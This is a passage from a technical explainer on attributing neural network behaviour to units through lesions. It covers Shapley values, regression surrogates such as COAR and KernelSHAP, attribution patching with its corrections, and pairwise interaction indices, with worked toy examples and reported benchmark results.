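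Predictions get worse the more the lesion sets differ from those used to fit the model. For a ResNet-18 that classifies small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the correlation was 0.74 when 10% of the filters were lesioned, the same fraction as in the fit. It fell to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%.

The method worked on language models without modification. For GPT-2, the score was the margin averaged over all the tokens of a short story. Over 1,000 stories, the average correlation was 0.89 with 1% of the units lesioned, 0.85 with 2.5% and 0.83 with 5%. Phi-2 answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, and each of its units was a block of ten weight-matrix rows. Over 500 questions, the correlations were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.58 at the same three fractions. GPT-2's correlations may be higher partly because averaging over many tokens smooths out erratic effects on single predictions. Shah and colleagues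 also used COAR's coefficients to choose units whose removal would correct a model's errors.

### What a coefficient measures

The coefficients are not Shapley values, and they depend on how many units the analyst lesions at a time. This is easiest to see if the analyst decides separately for each unit whether to keep it intact, with the same probability $p$. With enough runs, the regression coefficient of unit $i$ is then

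$$w_i = \mathbb{E}[v(S) \mid i \in S] - \mathbb{E}[v(S) \mid i \notin S]$$

which is the same difference between two averages that the subsampling search calculates. It equals the unit's average marginal contribution to an intact set that contains each of the other units with probability $p$. Regression usually estimates it with less noise than subsampling, because it accounts for the other units' effects in each run.

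In the three-unit example, restoring A raises the score only if C is intact and B is lesioned. This has probability $p(1-p)$, so that is the coefficient for both A and B. Restoring C raises the score unless both A and B are lesioned, so its coefficient is $1-(1-p)^2$.

| Probability of keeping a unit intact | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
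| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.9975 | 1.0925 |
| Approaching 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |

When $p$ is 0.5, the coefficients are the Banzhaf values. As $p$ approaches 1, they approach the single-lesion effects. No value of $p$ gives the Shapley values, because A's coefficient equals its Shapley value of 1/6 only when $p$ is about 0.21 or 0.79, and C's equals its Shapley value of 2/3 only when $p$ is about 0.42.

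However, averaging the coefficients over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 does give the Shapley values:

$$\int_0^1 p(1-p)\,dp = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \int_0^1 \bigl[1-(1-p)^2\bigr]\,dp = \frac{2}{3}$$

Suppose we restore each unit at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, so the units return in a random order. If unit $i$ returns at time $p$, each other unit has already returned with probability $p$. Averaging the effect of restoring unit $i$ over $p$ is therefore the same as averaging it over all orders, for any network.

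COAR fixes the size of the lesion set instead of deciding separately whether to lesion each unit, but with thousands of units this makes little difference. When it lesions 5% of a model's units, its coefficients correspond to $p = 0.95$. At that setting, a detector with one perfect backup gets less than a third of its Shapley value. Two analysts who lesion different fractions of the same network can therefore report different attributions without either making a mistake.

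The best fraction to lesion depends on the purpose. Shah and colleagues fitted predictive models for ResNet-50 using lesions of 5% and 10%, and each model predicted better for lesion sets close in size to those it was fitted on. Someone who plans to remove a few filters should therefore lesion few at a time. Larger lesion sets give backups more weight, but they must not be so large that the network stops working.

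### Weighting the runs to recover Shapley values

A linear regression can produce Shapley values if it gives the lesion sets the right weights. KernelSHAP, a popular algorithm for attributing predictions to input features, uses this fact, and the same mathematics applies to the units of a network. The Shapley values are the numbers $x_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{S \ne \varnothing,\,N} \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Bigl(v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i \in S}x_i - v(S)\Bigr)^2$$

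subject to the condition that they add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. The fraction is the weight of each intact set. The condition makes the fit exact for the intact and fully lesioned networks.

With three units, all six remaining intact sets have a weight of 1/3. If A and B each get the value $x$, C gets the remaining $1-2x$. The prediction is off by $x$ for {A}, {B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, by $2x$ for {A, B}, and by $1-2x$ for {C}. The squared errors add up to $12x^2-4x+1$, which is smallest at $x=1/6$. A and B therefore get 1/6 each and C gets 2/3, which are their Shapley values.

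The weights favour intact sets that contain almost all of the units or almost none. With 256 units, the sets with one lesion have about 64 times as much total weight as the sets with exactly half the units lesioned, even though there are vastly more sets of the second kind. The sets with only one unit intact have the same total weight as those with one lesion. About two-thirds of the total weight falls on networks that have lost more than a tenth of their units. A network like Inception-v3 has stopped working by then, so KernelSHAP would waste many runs, as random orders do without truncation. COAR avoids this by keeping the damage light, but its coefficients then describe only lightly damaged networks.

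KernelSHAP runs a sample of the lesion sets and solves the regression on that sample. If the units' effects add up exactly, it finds the exact values as soon as the sample determines every coefficient, which takes about as many runs as there are units. Otherwise the estimates are somewhat biased, as Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) point out in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, but the bias disappears as the sample approaches the full set of runs. In their tests, Leverage SHAP, a version that chooses its lesion sets more carefully, roughly halved KernelSHAP's average squared error.

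### What a linear fit misses

The main weakness of all these linear fits is that a sum cannot represent one unit backing up another. A has one coefficient, so lesioning A changes the prediction by the same amount whether or not B is intact. The table compares the scores in the three-unit example with the predictions of the best linear fit at $p = 0.9$.

| Intact units | Actual score | Predicted score |
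|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 1.01 |
| C and one detector | 1 | 0.92 |
| C only | 0 | 0.83 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.02 |
| One detector only | 0 | −0.07 |
| None | 0 | −0.16 |

Over random lesion sets drawn with the same probability, the predictions correlate at 0.96 with the actual scores. But when both detectors are lesioned, the fitted model predicts a score of 0.83, while the actual score is 0. The correlation can be this high because fewer than 1% of the runs lesion both detectors.

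Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear function is the wrong form for a network whose parts interact, but they argue that it predicts well anyway, and the correlations on large models support them. An analyst who wants to predict the effect of typical random damage can rely on such a fit. But anyone who chooses lesions deliberately may pick the combinations whose effects are lost in the average. For example, removing all the units with small coefficients would remove both A and B.

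The runs often contain the missing information. With 5% of ResNet-50's filters lesioned at a time, any given pair is lesioned together about once in 400 runs, or 250 times in 100,000. A linear function has no coefficient for the pair, so it cannot represent any interaction that shows up in those runs. Some surrogates add coefficients for pairs of units, but ResNet-50 has 258 million pairs of filters, too many to include them all. A practical precaution is to test the fit on lesion sets that disable suspected backups together, as well as on random ones.

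### Boosted trees and a correction

Decision trees can represent backup directly. A tree for the three-unit example would check whether C is intact, then whether A is, and then, if A is not, whether B is. These three checks are enough to predict all eight scores. *Boosted trees* add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Shapley values are easy to calculate exactly for boosted trees, even when they are not for the network.

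The fitted trees still differ from the network, so their Shapley values are not quite the right ones. Regression MSR, the method of Witter and colleagues, corrects the difference. By additivity, the network's Shapley values are those of the trees plus those of the error that the trees leave. Writing $f(S)$ for the trees' prediction, the estimate is

$$\tilde\phi_i = \phi_i(f) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl[v(S_k)-f(S_k)\bigr]\frac{g_i(S_k)}{D(S_k)}$$

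The first term is the trees' Shapley value for unit $i$. The second estimates the Shapley value of the error from $m$ sampled runs. $D(S)$ is the probability of drawing $S$, and dividing by it compensates for drawing some sets more often than others. The factor $g_i(S)$ comes from rearranging the Shapley formula so that each score appears once for each unit. It is positive if $S$ contains unit $i$ and negative if it does not:

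$$g_i(S) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!} & \text{if } i \in S \\[2ex] -\dfrac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

The older *maximum sample reuse* method, the "MSR" in the name, applies the second term to the scores themselves, without the trees. Every run contributes to the estimate for every unit, but the estimates are very noisy. If most runs score about 0.9, the estimate for a unit with a value of 0.004 comes from large positive and negative terms that almost cancel. Subtracting the trees' predictions first makes these terms much smaller if the trees fit well.

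The correction must be calculated on runs that were not used to fit the trees. Trees fit their training data closely, so their errors on that data are misleadingly small and would make the correction too weak. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the runs into ten parts. They fit trees to nine parts, calculate the correction on the tenth, repeat this for each part in turn and average the ten results. This procedure, called *cross-fitting*, makes the estimates unbiased. When they used all the runs both to fit the trees and to calculate the correction, the error with trees was typically 1.8 times as large, though the calculation was several times faster.

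With 40 runs per unit on eight datasets, the average squared error was 11 times lower than with random orders, 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than with Leverage SHAP. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the NeurIPS slides *Estimating Shapley Values for Explainable AI via Richer Model Approximations*, by Witter, Liu and Musco, gave ratios of 6.5, 3.8 and 2.6 instead.

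The tests also favoured trees in one respect. The units were input features, and each dataset had between 12 and 101. For the four datasets with 30 or more features, the model under study was itself a collection of decision trees, which Witter and colleagues chose because they could calculate its exact values for comparison. For the four smaller datasets the model was a neural network, and the boosted trees still had a lower average error than Leverage SHAP on three of them.

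For the 256 experts of Mixtral, 40 runs per unit would total 10,240 runs, compared with 255,000 for a thousand random orders. The method is therefore attractive for such a model, although the published tests do not include lesions to network parts. It is less promising for single filters or rows of weights, because the trees fit poorly and KernelSHAP does better when there are few runs per unit. COAR, for example, had only two to four lesion sets per unit for its largest vision models.

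### Reducing the number of runs

If only a few units matter for a given output, the analyst can build this into the fit. The *lasso* adds a penalty to the regression that grows with the total size of the coefficients:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\;\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Bigl(b+\sum_{i\in S_k} w_i - v(S_k)\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$$

A larger $\lambda$ sets more coefficients to exactly zero. The fit then only has to identify the units with nonzero coefficients and estimate those coefficients, which can take far fewer runs than there are units.

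Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, used this method to find which sentences in a prompt led a language model to its answer. The units are sentences, and a lesion deletes them from the prompt. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to fit an accurate model for 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of deleting both was nearly the sum of their separate effects.

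They also rescaled the score, predicting $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ instead of the probability $p$, because a sum of coefficients can take any real value while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. This transformation plays a similar role to the curve in functional contribution analysis, except that the analyst fixes its shape in advance.

The lasso is less suitable when many units each contribute a little, because its penalty removes small effects along with the noise. It also pulls the remaining coefficients towards zero. To correct this shrinkage, an analyst can use the lasso only to select units, then fit an ordinary regression to those units using data from new runs.

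Even a sparse fit describes only one input, and the next one needs new runs. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoided this by training a surrogate once and reusing it. Their method, AT2, also attributes an answer to parts of the prompt. It calculates the score of each part from how strongly the model's attention heads attend to it:

$$w_i = \sum_{h}\theta_h\,a_{hi}$$

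Here $a_{hi}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to part $i$ while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_h$ is a coefficient for that head. The researchers deleted random parts of many training prompts and chose the values of $\theta_h$ that best predicted the effects. AT2 needs no deletions for a new prompt, because the model computes the attention weights anyway. It was about as accurate as methods that run new deletions for every prompt, and several times more efficient.

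The coefficient $\theta_h$ measures how well a head's attention indicates which text influenced the answer, not how much the model depends on that head. A similar surrogate for a network's own units would need a quantity that takes little compute to calculate for each unit on each input and predicts the effect of lesioning that unit. The analyst would also have to test the surrogate on new inputs, because one that predicts new lesion sets well on its training inputs may still fail on others.

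## Replacing lesions with gradients

Gradients can be used to predict the effects of lesions without running them, and they take little compute to calculate for every unit on every input. The standard method is attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2022 as a fast substitute for activation patching. Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another prompt, and it needs a separate run for every unit. Attribution patching estimates the results of all these runs from a single gradient.

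### A derivative in place of a run

Write $M(a)$ for the score on the original prompt as a function of one unit's activation $a$. Everything before the unit stays as it was, and the model recomputes everything after it. If the unit's activation on the other prompt is $a+\delta$, the true effect of the patch is

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$$

When $\delta$ is small, the score changes almost in a straight line, so the first-order Taylor expansion gives a good estimate:

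$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the other, and the score rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation. The estimated effect of the patch is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. An attention head outputs a list of numbers, so the analyst multiplies the change in each number by that number's gradient and adds up the products.

One forward pass on the original prompt gives $a$ for every unit, and one on the other prompt gives $a+\delta$. A backward pass from the score on the original prompt gives all the gradients, because backpropagation computes the derivative for every intermediate value as it works back from the score to the input. After that, each unit takes only a multiplication, so the method needs three passes however many units there are. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, treat each neuron at each token as a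 separate unit and count 2.7 billion units in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so activation patching would take 2.7 billion runs.

The same formula estimates the effects of other lesions. For zeroing, $\delta$ is $-a$, and for mean replacement it is the mean minus $a$. Neither needs the second prompt.

To analyse many prompts, the analyst averages the estimates over them. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values first, so that a unit with positive effects on some prompts and negative effects on others still ranks high. This suits a search for units worth investigating. Keeping the signs instead gives an estimate of the unit's contribution to the average score.

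### A correct gradient can still miss a backup

Attribution patching can go wrong in two separate ways. The gradient may misjudge the effect of patching or lesioning one unit, and that effect, even when correct, may hide a backup. The three-unit example has only the second problem. Give each unit a dial that multiplies its output, with 0 for lesioned and 1 for intact, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the settings. The function

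$$f(a,b,c) = c\,(a+b-ab)$$

gives the right score for all eight lesion sets. Its derivatives are $c(1-b)$ for A, $c(1-a)$ for B and $a+b-ab$ for C. In the intact network all three dials are at 1, so the gradient is 0, 0 and 1.

These are exactly the single-lesion effects. The function is a straight line in each dial when the other two stay fixed, so the Taylor estimate has no error. Making the gradient more accurate therefore cannot reveal this kind of backup. At best, it lets attribution patching reproduce a single-lesion analysis with less compute.

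### Integrating along the diagonal

The gradient does reveal the backup if the analyst measures it in partly lesioned networks. Turn all three dials together from 0 to 1 and average each derivative along the way. When every dial is at $t$, the derivative is $t(1-t)$ for A and B and $2t-t^2$ for C, so the averages are

$$\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \int_0^1 (2t-t^2)\,dt = \frac{2}{3}$$

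These are the Shapley values. The reason is that $f$ is the *multilinear extension* of the lesion experiment, which turns the scores of the separate lesion sets into a smooth function:

$$F(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i \prod_{j \notin S} (1-x_j)$$

$F(x)$ is the expected score if each unit $i$ is intact with probability $x_i$, independently of the others. Its derivative with respect to $x_i$ is unit $i$'s average marginal contribution under those probabilities. Setting every probability to $t$ and averaging the derivative over $t$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, for the same reason that averaging regression coefficients over all lesion probabilities does.

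A real network need not follow its multilinear extension between the lesion sets. Suppose the toy network instead computes $c \cdot \min(1, a+b)$. Its scores for all eight lesion sets are the same as before, so its Shapley values are too. But on the diagonal, the derivative for A and B is $t$ up to the halfway point and 0 after it, while the derivative for C is $2t$ up to the halfway point and 1 after it. The integrals are 1/8, 1/8 and 3/4. An analyst cannot tell from the lesion scores alone which of the two sets of values the integral will give, because the integral depends on how the network responds to partial activations, which no lesion produces.

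Both sets of values add up to 1, because integrating the gradient along any path from the fully lesioned network to the intact one gives the full change in score. Comparing their totals therefore does not reveal how the two sets differ.

*Integrated gradients*, the general name for averaging gradients along a path, has two versions that correct different errors. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, distinguish moving one head at a time from moving all of them together. If only one head moves from its original activation to the patched one, the integral equals the true effect of patching that head. This corrects the gradient's error but does not account for backups, so in the toy network it gives 0, 0 and 1. It also needs a separate set of passes for every head. Moving all the heads together needs only one set, but mixes each head's own effect with its interactions.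 Zhang and Wang consider this a defect because they want single-head effects, but it is the reason to use the method when dividing credit among backups. The result is a Shapley value only under the condition above.

An analyst can avoid half-strength activations by taking gradients in networks with ordinary lesions. The analyst draws $t$ at random between 0 and 1, keeps each unit intact with probability $t$, and uses one backward pass to compute the gradient with respect to the dials. Each unit's gradient estimates its marginal contribution to that intact set, and the average over many draws is its Shapley value if each estimate is accurate. In the toy network, the gradient for A is 1 whenever B is lesioned and C is intact. This method needs far fewer passes than restoring units one by one, but any error in the gradient carries over into the Shapley values.

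### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for important units that attribution patching misses. They considered these misses more serious than ranking unimportant units too high, because an analyst can actually patch the top-ranked units and discard the mistakes, but never checks the units near the bottom. They found two common causes of the misses.

One source of error is saturated attention, where nearly all the weight is on one word. An attention head compares a *query* from the current word with a *key* from each earlier word, and the softmax function turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are two words and the first one's match score is 10 higher. Its weight is 0.99995, and small changes to the query hardly affect it. If the patched query makes the first word's score 2 lower than the second's, the weight falls to 0.12. That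 is a change of −0.88, but the gradient estimate is only −0.0005.

The remedy is to calculate this step exactly. For each query or key, the analyst computes the attention weights that the patch would produce, and applies the gradient only to what follows:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{fixed}} = (w_{\text{patched}} - w) \cdot \nabla_{w} M$$

Here $w$ stands for the head's attention weights. Calculating the new weights for all queries and keys adds less compute than two forward passes. On a factual prompt in the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B, this step accounted for most of the improvement in ranking attention units.

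The other cause is cancellation. A unit can affect the score directly and also have an opposite effect through later layers. Suppose a patch raises the score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, making it -0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which is ten times too small.

*GradDrop*, the remedy that Kramár and colleagues propose, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. The score for a unit is then

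$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \bigl|\hat\Delta_{\ell}\bigr|$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\hat\Delta_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. In a model with 24 layers, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.0. Blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and the other 22 passes give 0.01 each. The result is 0.053, five times the original estimate. It is no longer an estimate of the effect itself, but it may be enough to get the unit onto a shortlist.

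GradDrop can also help with self-repair, because one of its passes blocks the gradient through the layer that compensates. It doesn't help in the toy network, where B does not respond to the loss of A and blocking the gradient through B leaves A's gradient at 0.

The tests on Pythia-12B give mixed support for the explanation. Of the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect. Cancellation also varies from prompt to prompt, so GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts. They recommend both remedies for a single pair of prompts. Over many prompts, they recommend only the attention remedy for attention units and plain attribution patching for neurons.

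To check for remaining misses, they set aside the 1,024 top-ranked units and used subsampling on the rest, patching random subsets of units together. A statistical test on the results gives an upper limit on how large an effect the ranking could have missed. The limit relies on the assumption that effects roughly add up within a subset, and it tightens with more subsets.

### Correcting for curvature

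Saturation and cancellation are special cases of a score that does not respond to an activation in a straight line. Zhang and Wang treat the problem more generally by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \Phi$$

$H$ is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of the score with respect to the unit's activation, and $\Phi$ is the remainder. The middle term measures how much the response curves in the direction of the patch. The whole Hessian would take a lot of computation, but the term depends only on the product $H\delta$. The analyst gets this *Hessian-vector product* by computing the gradient, multiplying it by $\delta$, and differentiating the result with a second backward pass.

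For large patches, one correction can make the estimate worse. For example, if the score is $1-e^{-a}$, which levels off as the activation $a$ rises, and a patch raises $a$ from 0 to 3, the true effect is 0.95. The gradient at 0 is 1, so attribution patching gives 3. The second derivative there is −1, so the correction is −4.5 and the corrected estimate is −1.5, which is further from the true effect and has the wrong sign. Dividing the patch into five steps of 0.6 and correcting at each one gives 0.88. With $K$ steps, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

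Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects in the model. The table gives the results for the Mary-and-John task and for factual prompts.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
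| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Pythia-410M shows the overshoot from the example, and five steps correct it. Curvature is a less likely explanation for the factual results. When integrated gradients are applied to one head at a time, the estimate should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. Yet on factual prompts in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, ten steps left an error of 40.6%, almost the same as the error after the five-step correction. On the Mary-and-John task in Pythia-410M, 35 steps still left an error of 18.5%. Unless the score changes very abruptly along the path, something other than curvature must cause much of this error, perhaps a mismatch between the patch the researchers measured and the one whose effect the gradients estimate.

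Gradient estimates are much more accurate for typical components than for the most important ones, so looking only at the median error would overstate how well a correction works. On factual prompts, the median attention head in Pythia-410M had an error of 4.1% of its own effect, and one correction step reduced this to 1.1%. On the five heads with the largest effects, the error fell only from 68.7% to 65.6% of the range.

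The correction can still improve the estimates for individual units. In GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 has the seventh-largest true effect on the Mary-and-John task, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated this effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. One correction step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Across all 144 heads, the rank correlation with the true ranking hardly changed, going from 0.568 to 0.567.

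### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and not from the non-linear function at the patched unit. For a neuron with input $z$ and output $h = g(z)$, the chain rule separates the two:

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M''(h)\,g'(z)^2 + M'(h)\,g''(z)$$

The first term on the right is curvature in the rest of the network, and the second comes from the neuron's own activation function $g$. In three model families, the total curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as $g''(z)$, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with $\frac{1}{2}g''(z)\delta^2$ produced errors above 750%.

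That test is less decisive than it looks, because $g''(z)$ must be multiplied by $M'(h)$ to give the neuron's contribution to the curvature. This factor, the rate at which the score changes with the neuron's output, can be small or negative. The errors for different kinds of unit in Pythia-410M also suggest that the activation function matters a great deal for neurons.

| Unit | Median error of attribution patching | After one correction step |
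|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron, patched after its activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neuron, patched before its activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Whole signal between two layers | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Patching a neuron before its activation function instead of after it adds only that function to the path, but makes the median error eight times as large. The conclusion is better supported for attention heads, since no activation function directly follows a head's output. Analysts should patch neurons after the activation function, where the plain gradient is already accurate. Kramár and colleagues give the same advice, and doubt that gradients work well for whole layers.

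### Deciding which estimates to trust

Zhang and Wang also turn the correction into a warning sign. Their *reliability score* compares it with the original estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Despite its name, a high score means that the estimate is unreliable. When it is near 1, the correction is about as large as the estimate. In the example of the score that levels off, $\tilde R$ is 4.5/3 = 1.5, and for head 11 of layer 4 it was 1.32. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score was much more accurate once the researchers excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, where even a tiny absolute error is a large percentage of the effect.

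They propose calculating the score for every component and correcting only those it flags. But calculating the score includes calculating the one-step correction, so correcting each estimate then takes only an addition. The score is more useful for choosing which units need several steps or a real patch.

A real patch may also be faster. Each unit needs a separate Hessian-vector product, because a single product for all units would also include the curvature between them, which is often much larger than a unit's own. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed both approaches on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B. On the Mary-and-John task, the five-step correction took 169 seconds for 256 neurons in a layer. Patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 125 seconds, with no approximation error. Real patches need only forward passes, and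 a GPU can run many of them at once.

### Learning the error from a few real patches

If real patches are this fast, an analyst can use some of them to improve the estimates for the unpatched units. Each real patch gives the error of one estimate, $e_i = \Delta_i - \hat\Delta_i$. Zhang and colleagues found that these errors often have the same sign on a single prompt. In about half of the layers and prompts they tested on Gemma-2-9B, at least three-quarters of the neurons had errors of the same sign.

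Their method, Guided-AP, allows 256 real patches per layer. It sorts the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups, and patches eight neurons at random from each group. It then adds the median error of these 64 neurons to the estimate of every neuron it does not patch. It uses the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates and replaces those estimates with the true effects.

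The median matters because a few neurons have very large errors. If five neurons have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 but the mean is 0.20, and correcting by the mean would make most of the estimates worse. The sample also has to represent the neurons that remain unpatched. When the researchers instead took the median from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the average error on the Mary-and-John task was nearly twice what it was with no correction.

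With the same running time, Guided-AP had an average error 17% to 26% lower than spending every patch on the largest estimates. But the error was already small. In a comparison on 30 groups of prompts per task, plain attribution patching was off by 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect, and Guided-AP reduced this to between 0.7% and 1.2%. Adding the same number to the estimate for every unpatched neuron leaves their order unchanged, and both approaches already found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. Guided-AP therefore improves the estimated sizes of the effects, not the list of important neurons.

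Errors can also recur for the same unit across prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 real patches to attention heads on 50 groups of prompts, averaged each head's errors, and added this average to the head's estimated effect on 100 new groups. On factual prompts, this correction reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, with no patches on the new prompts. On the Mary-and-John task in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction increased the error by 52%.

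If a head's true average error is $\bar e$ and the correction is $\bar c$, the estimate improves only if the two have the same sign and $|\bar c| < 2|\bar e|$. For an average error of 0.1, any correction between 0 and 0.2 helps, and one of 0.3 doubles the error. The 1,600 patches went mainly to heads with large estimates on the prompts in question, and a head's error on such prompts may differ from its usual error. Zhang and colleagues consider this bias a likely reason for the failure. Patching each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid it, but more of the patches would then go to heads that hardly matter. Even where the correction worked, it had to be applied to between about 500 and 2,700 prompts before it saved more computation than the initial patches had used.

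### RelP: changing the backward pass

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three passes of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing a model's output back to its input. For most of the network, the coefficient comes from an ordinary backward pass that treats certain quantities as constants.

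The activation function GELU, for example, multiplies its input $x$ by $P(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. RelP holds $P(x)$ constant and uses it as the coefficient. At $x=-1$ the output is −0.159, so zeroing the input raises it by 0.159. The ordinary gradient there is −0.083, which predicts a fall of 0.083. RelP's coefficient is 0.159, the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point, so it predicts the rise exactly. RelP is not exact when the input is patched to a value other than zero. Changing $x$ from −1 to 1 raises the output by 1.0, and RelP predicts 0.32, which is still closer than the gradient's −0.17.

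RelP also holds constant the number by which normalisation divides the model's internal signal. This is reasonable when the patched signal is about the same size as the original. It is riskier for zeroing, because part of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured comes from normalisation amplifying the remaining signal when a head is removed.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 Mary-and-John prompts. The table shows the correlations for attention outputs and for the outputs of feed-forward layers.

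| Model | Attention: attribution patching | Attention: RelP | Feed-forward: attribution patching | Feed-forward: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP is much more accurate than the gradient for the feed-forward layers of the GPT-2 models, and it needs no extra passes. For attention in GPT-2 small, it is slightly worse than the gradient. RelP is least accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the comparison, so its near-perfect correlations in small models are weak evidence about large ones. An analyst also has to choose a suitable rule for each kind of layer, and to choose again for a new architecture.

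### Two robot models with opposite results

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found an even sharper difference between GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions, for instance by replacing a word with a synonym, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting the text. Then they estimated how much each layer's attention output contributed to the change in the predicted movement, and checked the estimates by patching a subset of the layers.

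The estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the real effects in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero. The most obvious failures in π0.5 came from instructions with reversed directions, for which attribution patching predicted the largest positive effects of any alteration, while real patching found negative ones. Excluding these instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097, and the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, which is also not significant.

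Attribution patching underestimated the effects in π0.5 most severely in the early layers, which is consistent with errors building up as the signal passes through more of the network. The patches were also coarse, each replacing a whole layer's attention output. Neither fact explains why the method worked in GR00T N1.7, where the patches were just as coarse. The two models differ in how they feed the instruction into the part that plans movements, but they differ in other respects too, so this comparison does not isolate the cause.

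An analyst working with a new model therefore needs to patch some units before relying on gradient estimates. The sample should include random units as well as top-ranked ones, because patching only the top-ranked units cannot reveal important units that the gradient missed. If the estimates agree with the patching results, they can reasonably replace single-unit patching on similar prompts, but not the multi-unit runs that reveal backups.

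## Measuring how units interact

A Shapley value cannot distinguish a backup from a weak contributor. In a second network, where A and B each always add 1/6 to the score and C always adds 2/3, the Shapley values are the same as in the three-unit example. But lesioning A and B together lowers the second network's score by only 1/3, compared with 1 in the three-unit example. *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-convex Games* points out that interactions affect the Shapley value but do not appear explicitly in its formula.

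To tell the two networks apart, an analyst has to measure units in pairs. For units $i$ and $j$ and an intact set $S$ that contains neither, the interaction is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

The interaction between two units is the effect of restoring both minus the sum of the effects of restoring each alone. It is zero if the effects are additive, positive if restoring both has a larger effect than that sum (synergy), and negative if it has a smaller one (redundancy).

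### The Shapley interaction index

Like a marginal contribution, $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ depends on which other units are intact. The *Shapley interaction index* averages it:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

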